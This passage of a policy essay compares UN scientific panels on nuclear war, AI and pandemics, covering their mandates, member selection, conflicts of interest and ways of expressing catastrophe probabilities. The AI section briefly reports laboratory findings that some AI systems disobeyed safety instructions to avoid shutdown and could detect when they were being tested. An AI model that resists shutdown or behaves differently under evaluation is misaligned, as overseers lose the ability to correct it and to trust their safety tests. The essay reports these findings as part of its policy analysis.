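In the resolution, the UN General Assembly justified a new study by pointing to advances in climate modelling since the last one, the 1988 *Study on the Climatic and Other Global Effects of Nuclear War*. That study followed two resolutions passed in 1985 and 1986, soon after scientists began to warn of a nuclear winter. It concluded that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of disrupting the environment worldwide. The new panel can use far better models of the atmosphere and of food trade.

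Guterres announced the panel's 21 members on 17 July 2025. According to the United Nations, they include experts on radiation, climate, agriculture, health and economics, all serving in a personal capacity. They must examine the local, regional and worldwide effects of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later, including those on public health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy. They will also identify subjects that need more research.

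The panel first met in September 2025 and has published no findings yet. It held a consultation at UN headquarters on 30 April 2026, during a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026), experts there cited research suggesting that even a limited nuclear exchange could reduce harvests and cause food shortages far from the fighting. The panel's report is due in 2027, when the General Assembly will consider it.

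The panel's mandate covers only what would happen after a nuclear war began, not how likely such a war is, how one might start or which policies would prevent it. This restriction is sensible because physicists and agricultural scientists can model smoke and crop losses without judging any government's intentions, whereas estimating the probability of war would require them to say which leaders might use nuclear weapons. A mandate that included such judgments would also probably have drawn more than the three votes cast against this one.

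The restriction also makes the report less useful for setting priorities. If the panel found that a certain war would kill two billion people, a government still could not tell whether to spend more on preventing the war than on preventing a pandemic, because it would also need to know how likely each was.

Even a study of effects depends on assumptions about the war, so the panel will have to decide how many warheads to include, how powerful they are and what they hit. A war between India and Pakistan would have very different effects from one between Russia and the United States. If the panel includes a very large war without saying how likely it is, readers may treat the worst case as a forecast, as has often happened with the highest emissions scenario in climate research.

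The panel could also lose credibility if its members seem to have made up their minds. The Japan Times reported that after the first meeting Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair, told reporters he hoped to influence nuclear-armed states by showing scientifically that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Tomonaga is a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, and his knowledge of its effects on health is directly relevant. But human extinction is a much stronger claim than mass famine, and it is the panel's job to assess whether the evidence supports it. Governments that opposed the study could use such remarks to dismiss a careful report.

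The panel is also temporary. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, called for nominees who could serve until October 2027, and the resolution provides for a single report. The previous UN study had no successor for almost four decades, and without a new mandate this one could become outdated in the same way.

### Artificial intelligence

Some early support for an international AI panel came from within the industry. In 2023 Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The commission would have established a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, much as the IPCC does for climate change. They expected it to struggle with a shortage of research and with attempts to politicise its work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who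 co-wrote the paper, now co-chairs the UN's panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

An advisory body to the Secretary-General proposed the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. Governments accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The Spanish and Costa Rican ambassadors to the UN then led the negotiations on how the panel would work, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The General Assembly established it without a vote on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

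That consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

Governments excluded military AI more firmly as they negotiated. In the opening paragraph of a June 2025 draft, the only reference to the non-military domain described the Global Digital Compact. In the next version, the limit applied to the resolution itself. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restricts the panel's own activities to the non-military domain.

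Neither of the two new panels can examine whether AI in an early-warning or command system might help to start a nuclear war. The nuclear panel studies only the effects of a war, and the AI panel is not allowed to study military uses of AI.

The AI panel must review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish an annual summary report, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. It can also issue briefs on specific topics. The panel has no dedicated budget. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose.

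The AI panel's members took up their posts on 12 February 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. The report took less than five months, compared with years for an IPCC report, partly because no government had to approve the text. The members broadly endorse the findings, but not all of them agree with every point.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes two main ways this could happen.

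One risk is misuse, since more capable AI systems could allow people with little training to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate financial markets or misuse biotechnology. The panel finds that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous organisms, but says researchers poorly understand the extent of this risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.

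The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human instructions and people can no longer stop them. The panel reports that there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which can make the results misleading and lead a developer to wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

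The panel thinks loss of control is becoming more likely because companies are giving AI systems more freedom to act without supervision and are using AI to develop further AI. AI reportedly writes 75% of these companies' new code, and some forecasters expect AI-assisted development to speed up progress.

The panel indicates that loss of control is becoming more likely but does not estimate how likely it is, over what period, or how many people it might harm. It also doesn't define "catastrophic", so the term could cover both a serious attack on a country's power grid and human extinction.

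The panel was more willing to use numbers for the economy. It cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters whose median estimate for US productivity growth by 2030 was about 1.2% a year, and close to 2% if AI advances rapidly. Researchers have run similar surveys on the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The answers vary widely and are weak evidence, but the panel could have reported them with a warning to show governments how far experts disagree.

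At the launch, both co-chairs were blunter than the report. According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or in the hands of malicious users. This is a fair summary of the findings. Ressa said the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high". That judgement depends on both how large the risks are and how much risk people should accept, and the report gives no basis for deciding either.

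Catastrophic risk is only a small part of the report, which covers seven areas, including jobs, health care, child safety and the neglect of most of the world's languages. This breadth helps make the panel relevant to countries that use AI but don't build it. It also means that catastrophic risk competes with other topics for space every year, as it does within the IPCC.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will present its next report in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The United Nations calls this the panel's first comprehensive report. In its session that begins in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate. Governments could therefore be judging the panel on only two reports, although its members' terms run until February 2029.

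### Other panels and the proposal for pandemics

The UN has other scientific bodies that deal with serious but usually less extreme dangers. The table lists three of them, along with a proposed panel on pandemics. Carlson and colleagues describe the two newest bodies as they stood in mid-2025.

| Body | Founding date | Mandate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation | December 1955 | Assess levels and effects of exposure to ionising radiation | Active; reports to the General Assembly every year |
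| Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution | June 2025 | Provide evidence relevant to policy without prescribing policy | Established, with a secretariat hosted by UNEP |
| Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance | Governments requested it in 2024 | Provide evidence for action on drug-resistant infections | In mid-2025, launch planned for the end of that year; governments' role undecided |
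| Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics | None | Assess pandemic risks and ways to reduce them | Proposal only |

The radiation committee was set up when atmospheric nuclear tests were spreading fallout around the world. Its reports help governments judge how much a given dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer. It does not estimate how likely a reactor accident or a nuclear war is, so it has the same basic limit as the new nuclear panel. It has lasted seven decades, partly because hospitals and nuclear power stations also expose people to radiation.

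Pandemics are the most surprising hazard to lack a large panel, given that one recently killed millions of people. Carlson and colleagues describe several groups that advise on pandemics, but all are small. The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on advisory groups that usually have 10 to 30 experts each. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank created in 2018, has 15 members and reports on how well the world is prepared. Another independent panel, with 13 members, reviewed the response to Covid-19.

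Carlson and colleagues think most such groups form after an emergency and concentrate on whatever mattered in the last outbreak. They want an intergovernmental panel that would take a longer view and draw on a much larger and more representative group of scientists. Research on pandemics grew so much during Covid-19 that officials could not keep up with it. Yet it left important questions open, such as how environmental and social changes affect the risk and which measures stop viruses from passing from animals to people.

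A panel of experts appointed by the G20 group of large economies endorsed the idea, as did the IPBES workshop on pandemics and several groups of researchers. During negotiations on the WHO Pandemic Agreement, Bangladesh and a group of African countries proposed texts that included an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemic Science and Technology. The provision disappeared from the public drafts after the sixth round of talks, and governments adopted the agreement without it in May 2025.

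Carlson and colleagues point out that governments could still create the panel at any time, either by founding it themselves, as they did with IPBES, or by passing a resolution in the UN General Assembly or the World Health Assembly. The WHO and other UN agencies could also set it up on their own initiative, which is how the IPCC began. But the agencies might hesitate to act without a request from governments, and a panel they created alone could have trouble raising money and being seen as legitimate.

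They think an intergovernmental panel might prompt more action than the existing monitoring board, because governments would take part in the work and formally receive the results. They admit that governments could weaken the findings. The hope for more action is plausible but hard to test. A report can be influential when negotiators need it, as the first IPCC report was for the climate convention, but the main pandemic negotiation has already produced its treaty.

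The panel's usefulness for studying global catastrophes would depend on its mandate. Carlson and colleagues emphasise diseases that spread from animals, but the pandemics most likely to threaten civilisation may be engineered ones, which involve laboratories, weapons programmes and research that is dangerous to publish. Governments would have to include these subjects explicitly, and some might object for the same reasons they kept military AI out of the AI panel's mandate.

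### Likelihood, consequences and gaps

Existing bodies differ greatly in how much of a risk they measure. The table includes the IPCC for comparison.

| Hazard | Body | Does it estimate likelihood? | Does it assess consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Asteroid warning network | Yes, for each known object | Mainly direct damage |
| Climate change | IPCC | Yes, for many physical changes, but not for global collapse | Yes |
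| Biodiversity loss | IPBES | Rarely; relies on scenarios | Yes |
| Nuclear war | Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War | No | Yes, with a report due in 2027 |
| Advanced AI | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | No figures so far | Described in words |
| Pandemics | No comparable panel | – | – |
| Supervolcanoes | None | – | – |
| Solar geoengineering | None of its own | – | – |

The pattern mostly follows how predictable each hazard is. An asteroid's path follows the laws of motion and doesn't depend on human decisions. Whether nuclear war or an AI catastrophe happens depends on what governments and companies choose to do, so estimating the likelihood of either would also mean judging those governments and companies.

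Even some relatively predictable hazards have no international panel. Geologists can estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt by dating the ash and rock from past eruptions, which gives them firmer evidence than anyone has about the chance of a nuclear war. Individual countries monitor their own volcanoes, but no UN panel assesses the effects of an eruption large enough to ruin harvests worldwide, or how countries should prepare for one.

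Solar geoengineering has no dedicated panel because governments disagree about whether to create one. The IPCC and the scientists who advise the parties to the ozone layer treaty have each assessed parts of the subject. In February 2024 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly, the governing body of UNEP, to set up a dedicated expert group, but withdrew the proposal when countries could not agree. Some countries feared that even studying the technology internationally would make its use seem more acceptable.

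Newer hazards are even less likely to have their own international body. No existing mandate clearly covers mirror life, which the Lancet commission left out because nobody has made any. IPBES deals with the decline of living nature, the WHO mostly with known kinds of disease, and the Biological Weapons Convention with weapons. A body that covers one hazard has no duty to look for others, so scientists who notice a new one must first persuade governments that it deserves a panel.

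## How members are nominated and kept independent

Governments that create a panel must decide how to choose its members. The method affects the panel's expertise and how much outsiders trust it, and it differs among the IPCC, the panel on nuclear war and the AI panel.

### From nomination to appointment

At the start of an IPCC assessment, governments nominate scientists for the bureau, negotiate intensely over the candidates and vote by secret ballot, according to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC by an association of science academies. Each region of the world has a fixed number of seats on the bureau.

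The bureau then looks for authors. Experts apply to their country's "focal point", usually an environment ministry or weather service, which forwards some of the applications (Tandon 2025, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*). Observer organisations, including UN agencies and NGOs, can also nominate people.

Under IPCC rules last revised in 2013 (IPCC 2013), the bureau members responsible for each working group finally choose the authors and can pick experts whom nobody nominated. They must aim for a range of views, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors. Each team should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more. Governments give general guidance and hear afterwards how well the bureau met these aims.

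For its seventh assessment, the IPCC (2025) received 3,771 nominations and chose 664 authors and review editors, about one in six. The US government disrupted its own nomination process that year, and only one author came from its National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, compared with eight in the previous cycle. But 55 authors work at US institutions, more than in any other country except the United Kingdom. Having several routes to nomination probably helped, because scientists could be nominated without their own government's support.

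The panel on nuclear war used a shorter procedure. UNODA's *Call for Applications* (2025) invited specialists in seven fields, from atmospheric science to applied economics, to nominate themselves within four weeks. Member states could also suggest people. Guterres then appointed 21 members to serve in a personal capacity, on the advice of UN agencies. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025), Cetto told governments that Guterres chose the members for their expertise while ensuring impartiality and a fair balance of regions and genders. Governments did not vote on the names, and the members made Cetto, a Mexican physicist, their chair.

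Governments disagreed over how much influence they should have over the AI panel. Developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

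The UN chose an open call, which drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres drew up a list of 40, which the General Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote.

The United States and Paraguay voted against the list. The United States objected to the panel rather than to particular members, and its representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, citing reports that he had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40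 names at once, so Ukraine could not reject one person without rejecting the other 39.

### Who takes part

The IPCC's authors have become much more diverse since 1990. The table combines the panel's figures with those from Tandon's article and Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*.

| Assessment | Authors | Women | From developing countries or economies in transition | Working in the global south |
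|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | About 100 | Under 10% | – | Under 20% |
| Sixth (2021–2023) | 721 | 33% | 44% | – |
| Seventh (in progress) | 664 | 46% | 51% | 42% |

The last two columns differ partly because many researchers from poorer countries work in richer ones. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. The IPCC's category also includes "economies in transition". These are mostly former communist states, and Tandon counts some of them as part of the global north.

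The regional mix of IPCC authors still differs greatly from that of the world's population. The IPCC's *Gender Action Team* (2026) reports that Europe supplies 29.1% of authors, Africa 15.7% and Asia 18.2%, although about half of all people live in the IPCC's Asian region. Women make up 51.8% of the authors on impacts and adaptation, but 43% on physical science and 41.6% on mitigation.

At least eight of the nuclear panel's 21 members are women, according to the biographies in UNODA's *Members of the independent scientific Panel on the effects of nuclear war*. The biographies also give a rough idea of the members' disciplines, which the team's figures do not cover. Most are physicists, chemists, earth scientists, doctors or specialists in farming and animal health. Few study politics or economics, yet one of the panel's three working groups must assess how a nuclear war would affect economies,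 societies and governments. The panel will probably need to use its power to commission studies and consult outside experts.

Researchers from poorer countries face obstacles before selection starts. Hughes and colleagues cite an IPCC study that found only half of the focal points in developing countries nominated anyone for the fourth assessment, compared with over 90% in developed countries. Scientists told the InterAcademy Council that some focal points did not know who the best candidates were, or gave more weight to politics than to qualifications.

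Authors from these countries can also have less influence once they join. Many lack access to expensive journals or a reliable internet connection, and some could not take part when meetings moved online during Covid-19. Coordinating authors from richer countries often have a research assistant to compile the literature, while those from poorer countries usually don't. Hughes and her co-authors add that colleagues tend to judge each other's authority by institution and publication record.

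Some authors drop out because of the workload, but their names stay on the chapter. The percentages in the table therefore overstate how much of the work researchers from developing countries do. The IPCC pays for their travel and has hired the consultancy EY to train authors and staff in inclusion, but neither measure improves the library resources available to them.

Selecting for geographical balance can also exclude useful experts. In the IPCC's fourth assessment, five of the seven regional chapters had no more than one contributing author from outside the region, although some of the leading experts on those regions lived elsewhere. The InterAcademy Council recommended including such experts when their contribution was essential, and the IPCC changed its rules accordingly.

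### Conflicts of interest

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors during its first two decades. That became a problem in early 2010, after critics found errors in the fourth assessment, most famously about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review.

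The reviewers gathered input from more than 400 people. Some complained that Pachauri advised energy companies and sat on their boards, and that authors assessed their own research. The reviewers did not investigate these complaints, but they recommended a strict conflict-of-interest policy. They also found that few people knew why the IPCC chose some authors over others, and called for formal selection criteria.

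The IPCC adopted most of this advice between 2010 and 2012. It revised its rules for selecting authors, limited its chair and other leaders to one term in the same office, and introduced a conflict-of-interest policy. It rejected a proposal to have governments elect the head of its secretariat.

Under the current policy, last amended in Sofia (IPCC, 2024), a conflict of interest is a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. The IPCC distinguishes this from bias, meaning a strongly held view. For example, an author who owns shares in a solar company has a conflict of interest because they could profit from a favourable chapter on solar power. If an author only believes in solar power, that is bias, and the bureau is supposed to balance that author with others who have different views.

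Before starting work, each author fills in a form about employment, investments, patents, research funding and other ties. The bureau members for the author's working group decide whether there is a conflict of interest. An author can usually resolve a conflict by, for example, selling shares or staying out of certain discussions. In exceptional cases, someone with an unresolved conflict can still take part if their contribution is unique. A separate committee must approve this and publish its reasons.

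The procedure has two weaknesses. The people who select an author also judge whether that author has a conflict of interest, so they have a reason to be lenient towards someone they want. The disclosure forms are confidential, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends, so outsiders can't check the decisions. Disclosure followed by review is nevertheless normal in scientific advice. An IPCC (2011) background paper found the same basic model at the national advisory bodies it examined, and a draft policy for IPBES used almost the same definitions.

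The AI panel started with less guidance. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and left open how the panel would set its working methods. After the vote in February, the British representative urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

### Why catastrophic risks are a harder case

The IPCC tries to limit bias by balancing people who disagree, which requires a large and varied field. The field that studies existential and global catastrophic risk is small and gets much of its funding from a few philanthropic donors, notably Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A panel could select authors with different nationalities and disciplines who had all relied on the same donor, and the quotas Bressler and Alstott propose for their panel's leaders would not prevent this.

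Even in climate science, one funder can support several IPCC authors. The Degrees Initiative, which funds research on solar geoengineering in developing countries, counts 14 of its grantees among the contributors to the IPCC's seventh assessment (*14 Degrees-funded researchers will help to produce the next IPCC climate report*, 2025). Fourteen people are only about 2% of the IPCC's authors, but they could be a large share of a smaller panel's experts on geoengineering.

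A researcher with a grant to study a danger may still assess it fairly. Under the IPCC's definition, the grant would probably count as a conflict of interest only if the researcher stood to gain directly from the report. But a whole field can benefit when governments take its subject more seriously, and disclosure forms are poorly suited to an interest that nearly everyone in the field shares.

Government employment is a problem for the independence of the panel on nuclear war. Its members, as listed by UNODA, include Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, and Zhao Wuwen of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's. They serve in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their employers, but they still depend on them for their careers. Other members have close ties to disarmament efforts. Sébastien Philippe, for example,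 belongs to the scientific advisory group that recommended the study.

Excluding everyone with such ties would leave the panel short of people who understand nuclear weapons. It could also exclude Georgiy Stenchikov, who did pioneering work in the Soviet Union on the climatic effects of nuclear war and would now be assessing research he helped start. The InterAcademy Council suggested that the IPCC consider how far authors would be reviewing their own work. Some overlap is unavoidable in a field this small, so members who had no part in a disputed study should have the final say on it.

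Many leading AI experts work for the companies whose products a panel must assess. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the AI panel's 40 members work mainly for a large US technology company. Governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of the industry, but Oweke doubts whether it can be. The IPCC has accepted similar ties. Its current authors include an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco and five people from a Saudi petroleum research centre.

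Company researchers can know things about AI systems that outsiders don't. They could stay out of discussions of their own employer's products, but a general finding that advanced AI is dangerous would affect all of these companies. People in the field also often move between universities and companies, and the IPCC's policy would miss some of the resulting conflicts of interest because it covers only current interests. An academic with a pending application to an AI company would have to consider disclosing it, but one who hoped to work there next year would not.

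### Whose values?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the methods used to study existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They were criticising their own field, since Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp is the lead author of *Climate Endgame*.

In a 2024 version, Cremer and Kemp object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they think dominates the field. It defines existential risk by the enormous value that a future civilisation might lose, rather than by human extinction. They trace this definition to utilitarianism (judging actions by their effect on total wellbeing), longtermism (giving great moral weight to the far future) and transhumanism (favouring the use of technology to transform human beings). They argue that most people don't share these values, and that the approach suits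 elites who are adding to the risks.

One critic from the effective altruism movement, whose donors fund much of this research, replied that democratic control of funding would make it almost impossible to fund projects with a low chance of success or find neglected causes. The critic was less worried about democratic methods in governance. Another question was whether a citizens' assembly advised by a funder's own staff would choose very differently from the funder.

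The point about long shots is good but matters little for a panel that reviews existing research and doesn't fund any. Cremer and Kemp's criticism applies most strongly to the choice of questions. Whether to treat extinction as far worse than the death of half of humanity is an ethical question, unlike how much smoke a burning city produces. A panel could avoid some of this dispute by defining its subject by the number of deaths. It would still need members from outside the field's main centres, and a bureau would find few of them if it selected people by their publications on existential risk.

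### What each method gains and loses

| Method | Expertise | Independence | Government support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected bureau chooses authors (IPCC) | Room for hundreds of specialists, but focal points can overlook good candidates | Governments don't pick the authors, but they elect the people who do | Strong, because governments take part from the start |
| Secretary-General appoints (nuclear war) | Anyone can apply, but 21 people can't cover every subject | No government vote; much depends on one official's judgement | Weaker, because governments can disown a panel they did not choose |
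| Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints (AI) | A very large pool of candidates for 40 places | Governments vote on the list as a whole, so it is hard to remove one person | A public majority, but also a public record of who objected |

A conflict of interest matters more on a small panel. One compromised author among 664 can do limited damage, especially when others write and review the same chapter. On a panel of 21, that person might be the only specialist in a subject.

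Appointment by the Secretary-General can also bring some informal support from governments. Zhao almost certainly needed his employer's permission to join the nuclear panel, which suggests that China at least tolerates the study, though that is much less than a commitment to accept the findings.

A panel covering all catastrophic risks would probably do best with an elected bureau, because it would need many specialists and the cooperation of governments that control much of the relevant information. It should let experts apply without going through their governments, as the two newer panels did. It should also publish its authors' employers, funders and other relevant interests, so that readers can tell whether a chapter's authors all depend on the same donor.

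## Stating probabilities for events without a track record

Bressler and Alstott's template requires every report on a specific risk to cover how likely the catastrophe is, but gives authors no common way to express that likelihood. The IPCC uses calibrated language, a set of fixed words that each stand for a defined level of probability or confidence. This works well for questions such as how far sea level will rise, but poorly for chances far below 1%, where many estimates for global catastrophes fall.

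### The IPCC's two scales

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a confidence scale and a likelihood scale with seven main terms.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
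| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between sources as low, medium or high. Stronger evidence or greater agreement allows more confidence, but there is no fixed formula. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two ratings and assign no confidence level.

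Confidence is different from probability, since someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know, and to explain in each chapter how they reached their judgement. They suggest that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

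The likelihood scale stops being useful to governments at its lower end, where a 1-in-200 chance and a 1-in-100,000 chance are both "exceptionally unlikely". If the event would kill all 8 billion people, the first means 40 million expected deaths and the second means 80,000.

Likelihood terms also mean little without a time period. The IPCC would call an event with a 1-in-200 chance each year "exceptionally unlikely" in any given year, but "about as likely as not" to happen at least once in a century, because its chance over 100 years is 39%.

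Authors are also supposed to state a likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence in it. Few experts could honestly claim that much confidence about an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic, so a panel that followed the rule would give no probabilities for the hazards governments most need help with.

A better scale could build on the IPCC's guidance, which already has a category for findings known only to the nearest factor of ten. A panel could divide the range from 1 in 10 down to 1 in a million into five bands, each covering a factor of ten. The IPCC uses a single term for the lowest four. Every estimate would need a stated period, such as "by 2100", and a defined event, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. The panel could rate its confidence separately and publish a band even when that confidence was low.

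It should also keep the same denominator throughout. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers think a 1-in-700 chance is higher than a 1-in-500 chance, because 700 is the larger number. A range such as "between 100 and 1,000 in a million" is clumsy but harder to misread.

### Where estimates come from

Asteroids come closest to having a track record. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 km across has a 1-in-100-million chance of hitting Earth in any year, or about 1 in a million per century. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a figure for large impacts one-tenth as high. In 2022, Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to calculate that an extinction-level impact has a chance of around 1 in 300 million in the next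 century. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of 300, probably in part because they don't all describe the same size of asteroid. Even good data on impacts don't establish how large an asteroid would have to be to kill everyone.

Geologists can count past supervolcano eruptions, but there are few. Suppose they found four of a certain size in 200,000 years. That would suggest a chance of about 0.2% per century, but with so few events, the true rate could plausibly be a quarter of that or two and a half times as high. Older eruptions are also easier to miss, because erosion removes the evidence and later deposits bury it.

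Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so estimates for nuclear war often start from near misses. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Researchers can multiply the frequency of such incidents by the chance that one leads to war, but that chance is largely guesswork. Ten serious incidents in 80 years would imply an annual risk of 0.125% if each had a 1% chance of escalating, and 1.25% if each had a 10% chance.

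The long absence of nuclear war is only limited evidence that the risk is low. If the risk had been 3.7% every year, the world would still have had about a 5% chance of going 80 years without a nuclear war.

Computer models mostly help estimate the consequences of a nuclear war, not its likelihood. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend judging causes and effects separately in such cases. A panel could then report high confidence that a particular nuclear war would cause famine and admit that it had little idea how likely that war was.

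For advanced AI and engineered pandemics, probabilities come mainly from expert elicitation, a structured method of asking specialists for estimates. Critics doubt that these estimates mean much. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number for the "probability of doom" because the real considerations are too hard to keep in mind. The column's first example is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%.

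The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told an interviewer that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, but that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the wartime analysis that could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, thought Compton had invented the number and that it was far too high.

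*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough probability estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and managers still had to decide whether to launch. This argument supports asking experts but gives little reason to trust whatever they say. A panel would need to know how much the answers depend on which experts it asks and how it asks them.

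### The forecasting tournament

The best evidence on that comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 experts, mainly on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead.

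Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams over several stages and could revise them. The organisers paid for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others. Because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, they also rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's answers.

The table combines medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with figures for individual hazards from the same tournament, whose results the institute published in 2023. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

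| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The IPCC's scale would have hidden much of this disagreement. The two medians for nuclear extinction differ by a factor of seven, but both fall in the scale's "exceptionally unlikely" category.

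Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term.

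Some participants gave more ordinary reasons in comments on the announcement. They had to argue in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one said that replies often took more than a week. That person also spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. A panel whose authors met in person might do better, although the IPCC's warning about groups converging too easily would then apply.

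The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who already took extinction seriously may have been more willing to spend months discussing it, which would have raised the experts' median.

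The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of respondents. In a separate survey by the institute, college graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When researchers showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, in a follow-up and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would probably shift less, but a panel would be unwise to assume so without testing both formats.

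When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so. Both groups had also been too optimistic about green technology. They had expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually removed.

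Individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that, as expected, did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to ask many people.

The most important result for a panel is that forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks, including extinction. A panel therefore can't settle disagreement about these risks by picking the forecasters with the best scores so far.

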